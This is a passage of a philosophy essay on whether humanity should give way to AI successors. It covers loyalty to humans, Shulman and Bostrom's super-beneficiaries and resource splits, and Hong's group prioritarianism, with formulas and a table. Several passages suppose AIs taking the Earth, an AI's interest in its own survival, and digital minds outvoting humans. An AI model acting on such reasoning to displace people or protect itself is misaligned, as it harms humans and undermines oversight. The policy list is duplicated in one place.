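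The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that belonging to a species is an arbitrary fact about chromosomes and interbreeding. If we discovered that half of our neighbours had always been made of silicon, we probably wouldn't mind. Grau replies that Williams meant "human being" in the everyday sense, not the biological one, and that the silicon neighbours would still be human in that sense. This answers Savulescu's objection, but it could also weaken Williams's appeal to loyalty as a defence against replacement by AI. If silicon neighbours can be human, AIs that had grown up among us for generations might eventually count as some of us.

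A harder objection is that people have also been loyal to their race. The teaching outline *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* asks which group loyalties are acceptable. The answer depends partly on how the loyalty leads people to treat outsiders. Racists mistreat people who exist and can suffer from it. If Nebel is right, nobody suffers when we decline to build our successors, so the comparison with racism fails in that respect. It would be far more apt if we had already built them and mistreated them because they weren't human.

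Williams saw a further difference between humanism and racism, but it may not last. Oppressed people have won their freedom partly by speaking for themselves, but animals never will, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. AIs could ask us why their interests counted for less than ours, and "because you aren't one of us" would sound much worse as a reply to someone who had just asked.

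### When the successors are vastly better

Someone who wants humanity to give way to AI successors could accept all these reasons for loyalty and still say that a large enough superiority would outweigh them. This is a problem for any finite margin by which we require successors to be better, as in the example of the town and its statue. Shiller adds that a lasting utopia would keep producing benefits in every later generation, so if they all count, the total could exceed almost any margin we chose.

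How much this should worry us depends on whether replacing humanity means killing people now alive or only that the species does not continue. Most of us think no excellence in their successors would justify killing living people. The reasons against letting the species end are weaker, and it is less absurd to suppose that something sufficiently wonderful could outweigh them.

However, suppose Nebel's premise is right, and existing isn't better for an AI than never existing. Then the case for creating the AI for its own sake is equally strong whether its life would be worth 50 or 5,000. A superior AI could still benefit those of us who already exist, by curing our diseases or writing music for us. But we would have to be around to enjoy those benefits, so they are reasons to have AI that helps us, not AI that replaces us.

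### Preferring our own kind

Other opponents of replacement don't want to rely on a theory of value. They concede that it would be hard to justify a definition on which only biological humans matter, but say they prefer their own kind. They prefer their relatives to strangers with similar traits, and they wouldn't sterilise or kill their relatives to make room for people who were smarter, kinder and happier. They object to successionism because accepting it would mean giving up this preference and being glad about it.

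Their critics reply that a preference isn't worth endorsing merely because it is innate. Many people have an urge to hurt those who oppose them, and they try hard to control it. Not everyone has the preference, either. Some people feel no closer to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to the AIs of that time, and others can imagine meeting an AI that they would love as they love a child. The family example is also weaker than it looks. Killing or sterilising people against their will is wrong even if nobody is partial to them, and Shiller doesn't propose doing either.

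The preference shows that people can have good reason to turn down a replacement without denying that it is better, just as a bride can have good reason to keep her wedding dress. But a stranger need not find her dress irreplaceable, and a preference for humans doesn't show that Faggella, who has his own preferences, is mistaken. An AI might also prefer its own kind, and if such partiality justifies humans in keeping the Earth, it is hard to see why it wouldn't justify AIs in taking it.

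Still, it matters how many people have a preference. If nearly everyone alive wants humanity to continue, anyone who set out to end it would be overriding what billions of people care about, and Shiller says his argument doesn't justify doing that. This objection would no longer apply if people changed their minds. If our great-grandchildren prefer artificial children to biological ones, our present partiality gives them no reason to choose otherwise.

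### Keeping minds that already exist

Cohen's principle favours whatever is valuable and already here, regardless of species, so if we build minds of the kind Shiller describes, it will favour them too. We would then have reason to keep them even if building them had been a mistake, and even if their owner could run a better mind on the same computers. On Nebel's principle, we would have this reason out of concern for the minds themselves, if their lives could go well or badly for them. A conservative can therefore agree with Sutton that we should hesitate to press the button. But the reason not to press it can be outweighed, and we may press it in self-defence, just as a parent may defend herself against a grown-up child who is trying to kill her.

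People who oppose replacement have a much easier case before the successors exist, because they can decline to build them without depriving anyone. Once the successors exist, opponents could restore a purely human world only by destroying valuable minds or by waiting for them to die out, which might take a very long time.

An AI that accepted Cohen's view would also have reason to keep existing people, even if it were far more excellent than any human and could use our resources to make something better. It might also value us for our history, since we would have made it. A maximising AI would have no such reason to keep us, and by its own standard it should step aside as soon as someone designed a better AI. An AI that hoped to last would therefore be safer among those who accepted Cohen's view.

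This protection has limits. Cohen's view would give the AI a reason not to kill any of us but no reason to help us have children, so it could let the human population dwindle and regret only the individual deaths. Its reason to keep us alive would also be pro tanto, so a sufficiently better replacement could outweigh it. Like the statue in the square, we would depend on someone else's choice of how much better the replacement had to be.

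## Humans and digital minds living side by side

AI could have a great future without replacing us. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that humans and digital minds, which run on computers, could both do extremely well in the same world. But some digital minds might benefit far more than we do from the same resources, which would give them a strong claim to nearly everything.

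Shulman and Bostrom call such a mind a *super-beneficiary*, "a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". The idea goes back to Nozick's 1974 "utility monster", which gains so much from whatever it consumes that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. A super-beneficiary needn't have a higher moral status than a human, or even enjoy life more. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, the digital minds would get 120 times as much life from it.

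### How a mind could be more efficient than ours

Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways digital minds could get more well-being than humans from the same resources, including a lower cost of living and greater speed. Computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might fit thousands of subjective years into one calendar year. Designers could also leave out the boredom and satiety that limit human pleasure, and might even create pleasures more intense than any we can feel. They wouldn't have to copy any imbalance between pain and pleasure that evolution gave us. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, but no single meal or mating improves them nearly as much, so evolution may have favored a greater capacity for extreme pain than for extreme pleasure.

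Digital minds could also have greater well-being than humans in other ways, depending on what well-being is. If it consists in getting what you want, a designer could make a mind whose only desire is already satisfied, such as a desire for there to be at least fourteen stars. If it includes knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds could have more of each than humans do.

The post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects to parts of this list. The first route relies on software being easy to copy, but a billion digital minds that each needed as much as a human would be no more efficient than we are. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might also repeat it for ever, which would be a poor life if a good life needs a balance of different things.

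*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts on how much of all digital minds' welfare would belong to minds with over 1,000 times the human capacity for welfare, ten years after the first digital mind is created. The median answer was 7.5 per cent and the most common was zero, although the sample probably over-represented people who take digital minds seriously. Some respondents doubted that anyone could build such minds so soon, and others doubted that the comparison made sense. But the question was about each mind's capacity for welfare, so a mind with a human capacity would not have counted towards this share, however little electricity it used.

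*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that there are good but inconclusive reasons to think that some AIs already have well-being.

### A split that might suit both sides

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- (A) humans get 100 per cent of resources;
- (B) super-beneficiaries get 100 per cent;
- (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" compares three ways of dividing resources: (A) humans get everything, (B) digital minds that benefit far more from resources than humans do get everything, and (C) those digital minds get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent. According to the paper, a total utilitarian would consider C about 99.99 per cent as good as B, and from an ordinary human perspective C may be at least 90 per cent as desirable as A. We therefore have reason to make C more likely before we know which side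 would otherwise get everything. Doing so would also hedge against being wrong about ethics.

If super-beneficiaries turn resources into well-being at a constant rate, leaving 0.01 per cent of resources to humans reduces the super-beneficiaries' well-being by 0.01 per cent. For that share to equal what humans have today, digital minds would have to make the world 10,000 times as rich as it is now. If they made it only 100 times as rich, humans would have to live on 1 per cent of what they have now, which would probably not keep most of them alive.

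The critical post also points out that Shulman and Bostrom don't really argue for the figure of 90 per cent. Presumably they think extra resources do little for people who are already very rich. But Bostrom suggested in earlier work that a technologically advanced society might find new and expensive ways to make human lives much better, in which case a small share could be a larger sacrifice than it seems.

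### Replacing humans one at a time

Policy C is a compromise between people who disagree about what would be best. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, looks for a theory on which keeping some humans *is* best, even if well-being is all that matters and we should always bring about the best outcome. He wants to persuade people who accept both of these assumptions, though he thinks there may well be other reasons to keep humanity.

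Hong assumes that the resources for one happy human life could support ten super-beneficiaries, or "supers", each with 100 times as much well-being. Under his principle of Beneficent Replacement, replacing a happy human in any population with ten such supers results in a better population.

A population starts with 100 humans who each have a well-being of 1. After one swap there are 99 humans and 10 supers, which is better according to the principle. After a second there are 98 humans and 20 supers, which is better again. After 100 swaps there are 1,000 supers and no humans. If each population is better than the one before, the last is better than the first and every mixture in between.

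The standard theories all accept each step:

- On the *total view*, the first swap raises the total from 100 to 1,099, and the last brings it to 100,000.
- On the *average view*, the first swap raises the average from 1 to about 10, and the last brings it to 100.
- On the *prioritarian view*, extra well-being counts for less the better off someone already is. If we take the square root of each individual's well-being before adding, a human counts for 1 and a super for 10, so every swap loses 1 and gains 100.

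Prioritarianism would not protect humans from replacement by digital minds, though it might seem the most likely view to do so because humans would be the worse-off individuals. It gives priority to improving the lives of the worse off, and replacing one human with ten happier digital minds improves nobody's life. Even if well-being above the best human level counted for nothing, the ten new lives would still outweigh the one lost.

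We could block the chain by saying that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, which is close to Nebel's premise that nobody benefits from coming into existence. Hong agrees that this works, but it makes any two of the populations incomparable, so we can't then say that a world with no humans would be worse than one that humans and supers share.

### Counting groups as well as individuals

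Hong's solution is to apply the prioritarian idea to groups. Suppose a nature reserve would give 100 polar bears 5 units of well-being each, while a shopping mall on the same land would give 1,000 people 1 unit each and leave no bears. The mall produces twice as much well-being, but many people would choose the reserve. People usually explain this by the value of biodiversity. Hong thinks we can explain it by the idea that we should be fair to groups as well as individuals.

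On his view, the overall good of a world with supers and humans is

*O* = *g*(*w*ₛ) + *g*(*w*ₕ)

where *w*ₛ is the total well-being of the supers, *w*ₕ is the total well-being of the humans, and *g* is a concave function, so that each further unit of a group's well-being adds less good than the one before. The more supers there are, the less another ten of them add. At some point they add less than one more human would, and Beneficent Replacement is false.

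Suppose *g* is the square root, supers are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, and there are 100 units of resources to divide. If the supers get everything, the overall good is √100,000, or 316.23. An even split gives 230.7. The best split gives the humans about 0.1 per cent and the supers 99.9 per cent, for a total of 316.39. If the supers were 10,000 times as efficient, the best split would give humans 0.01 per cent, the same as in policy C. If *g* is a logarithm, the best split gives each group 50 per cent.

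Hong doesn't give a general formula, but it is easy to derive one for *g*(*w*) = *w*^*p*, where *p* is between 0 and 1. Let *r* be the supers' efficiency relative to humans, and *x* the human share. The best split is the one at which a little more would do equal good on either side, so *r*^*p* · (1 − *x*)^(*p* − 1) = *x*^(*p* − 1). Solving for *x* gives

*x* = 1 / (1 + *r*^(*p*/(1 − *p*)))

The table shows the results. Its last row uses a function more concave than the logarithm, which we get by setting *p* to −1 in the formula.

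| *g*(*w*) | Human share if supers are 1,000 times as efficient | If they are 10,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| *w*^(3/4) | One billionth | One trillionth |
| √*w* | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| *w*^(1/4) | 9% | 4% |
| log *w* | 50% | 50% |
| −1/*w* | 97% | 99% |

All these functions give priority to the worse-off group, and Hong has no independent argument for any one of them. He uses the square root because it is simple. So on his theory humans should get something, but how much depends almost entirely on which function is used, and he leaves that choice open.

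The square root also makes human extinction a surprisingly small loss. The best split scores only about 0.05 per cent higher than giving the supers everything. If the overheads of sharing the world with humans, such as keeping some places warm and full of oxygen or running a second legal system, used up more than about 0.1 per cent of all resources, the world without humans would score higher. The logarithm avoids this problem because it falls to minus infinity as a group's well-being approaches zero, so no gain to the supers could compensate for leaving humans with nothing.

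### Which groups count

Hong's view becomes ordinary prioritarianism if each individual is a separate group, and something like the total view if humans and supers are all one group. Both of those views accept Beneficent Replacement, so Hong's view can reject it only if the line between groups falls between humans and supers.

Hong suggests that a grouping matters when it helps explain large differences in well-being. Being human or a super would explain such a difference, but having a surname that begins with K would not. He admits this is only a heuristic. He says we can't identify the relevant groups without consulting our judgements about who should get what, and he compares this to David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which relies on our judgements about counterfactuals to decide which possible worlds are similar. The method is reasonable, but anyone unsure whether humans deserve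 a share as a group will be equally unsure whether humanity is a relevant group.

The number of groups also matters. With the square root and an efficiency of 1,000, counting 200 human peoples as separate groups raises the human share from 0.1 per cent to about 17 per cent. If humans are one group and there are 1,000 equally efficient kinds of super-beneficiary, the human share falls to about one millionth. The second case is plausible, since Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from each other more than a human differs from a cat.

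Adding a group can also make a world look better when it obviously isn't. Hong imagines a population with a total well-being of 1,000 that splits into two groups when some people start oppressing the bald. The bald end up with slightly less than 500 and everyone else with 500. If we take the square root of each group's total and add the results, the overall good rises from about 32 to about 45. To avoid calling this an improvement, Hong adopts the Strong Group-Affecting Principle, which says that populations containing different groups are incomparable. But this principle also implies that creating a group through oppression doesn't make the world worse.

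The same principle makes a world with only humans incomparable with a world that contains humans and supers. Hong welcomes one implication of this, that we have no reason to create supers. But it also follows that creating them wouldn't make the world worse, even if they made every human miserable. A theory meant to protect humanity should surely imply that creating supers would make the world worse in that case.

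Once supers exist, Hong's principle lets us compare keeping humans with letting them die out. He explains that humanity belongs to both worlds because it has already existed. Extinction would therefore be worse than sharing the world with supers, provided sharing has no large overheads.

In his other difficult case, Neglect the Masses, a few royals live magnificently while an astronomical number of people have lives barely worth living. The masses have more well-being in total. We can either double the well-being of everyone in the masses or create one more royal with a merely okay life. If *g* is concave enough, we should create the royal. The square root and the logarithm don't have this result, but −1/*w* does if the masses are numerous enough. Under the logarithm, a 1 per cent gain for all the masses is still worth no more than a 1 per cent gain for the royals, which is a milder version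 of the problem.

Hong considers measuring a group's well-being in a way that gives less weight to its size. He also considers accepting the result, because from an insect's point of view we are the few. A theory that always favoured the masses might give everything we have to insects, and one that always favoured the few might give it to supers.

### When there is not enough for everyone

Hong's reason to protect humans is that they would be the worse-off group, while Cohen's is that they are valuable and already exist. A very rich world could satisfy both reasons, but they lead to different results when resources are scarce.

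Suppose the last 1,000 humans live beside a dam that produces just enough energy to keep them alive, and supers could use this energy 1,000 times as efficiently. If the supers don't exist yet, Cohen's principle clearly favours the humans, though a large enough gain might outweigh their claim. Hong says only that creating the supers would make the world neither better nor worse.

Suppose the supers are already running. With the square root, the best split gives the humans not quite enough energy for one person. With *w*^(1/4), it keeps about 90 humans alive, and with the logarithm, 500. Cohen's principle does no better here, because the supers are also existing valuable things, and the energy that keeps one human alive could keep ten supers going. He gives no rule for such conflicts. He could still say that humans have a special reason to save other humans because "they are us", but this would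 not persuade a super who controlled the dam.

The humans' best defence may be that they own the energy. Shulman and Bostrom note that many non-utilitarians think it wrong to take people's possessions and give them to whoever would benefit most. This protects the humans only while they own the dam. If everyone relied on a state income instead, an equal payment to every mind could fall below what a human needs to survive. But according to the critical post, a state could pay humans more because they need more, just as many countries already pay disability benefits without anyone calling this unfair to people who aren't disabled. That is a good answer as long as the state can afford it, but by the dam, every extra payment to a human would shut down ten supers.

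Hong's view also has an awkward consequence when resources are scarce. He accepts that a group's past well-being counts. If the ancient Egyptians had a golden age, that might be a reason to give a chocolate bar to a non-Egyptian today. Humanity has thousands of years of well-being behind it and the first supers would have none, so humans would begin as the better-off group. With the square root, and if past resources did people as much good as future ones would, humans should get nothing more unless the remaining resources exceed 1,000 times what humanity has already used. That condition is easy to meet if there are galaxies to divide, but probably not if there is only one planet with a few centuries' supply of energy.

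Unlike Cohen's principle, Hong's view gives us a reason to make sure that there are humans in future generations. But if we could painlessly replace everyone alive with equally happy new humans, the group's total would stay the same, so Hong's formula would give us no reason to object, while Cohen's principle would give us a reason for each person replaced. Someone could accept both views, but in the dam case they would still have to let most of the humans die.

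### Whether a tiny share is enough

A value conservative shouldn't judge Policy C by the percentage it sets aside, even one as small as 0.01 per cent. If a town grew to 10,000 times its size and left the old statue standing in its square, it would have preserved the statue, even though the statue was now a tiny part of the town. If it melted the statue down and saved only a finger, it would have kept 1 per cent of the bronze but lost the statue. Similarly, the share under Policy C would preserve what people already value if total wealth had grown enough, but not otherwise.

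Even if humans survive in comfort, something worth keeping may be lost. Shulman and Bostrom compare supporting humans to supporting other minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. White rhinos, however, don't decide how large their reserve is. Digital minds with equal votes would soon outnumber us, and could then change the property laws that our share depended on. Someone who values human self-government would regard that as a loss even if every human were rich.

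Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority of them want to keep the arrangement. But it may be wrong to engineer someone's consent before they exist. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, since it may have no natural ones to leave alone. That is true, but a programmer who could choose any preferences has less excuse for choosing ones that suit us.

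*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) proposes that AIs should come to see people's good as partly their own. On this view, an AI gives more weight to those who carry more of what makes it that particular AI, including memories and projects that few others share. It would have a reason of its own to protect people it had known well. But this reason would be weak for people it had never met, so the AI might take excellent care of its old colleagues and leave other people with very little.
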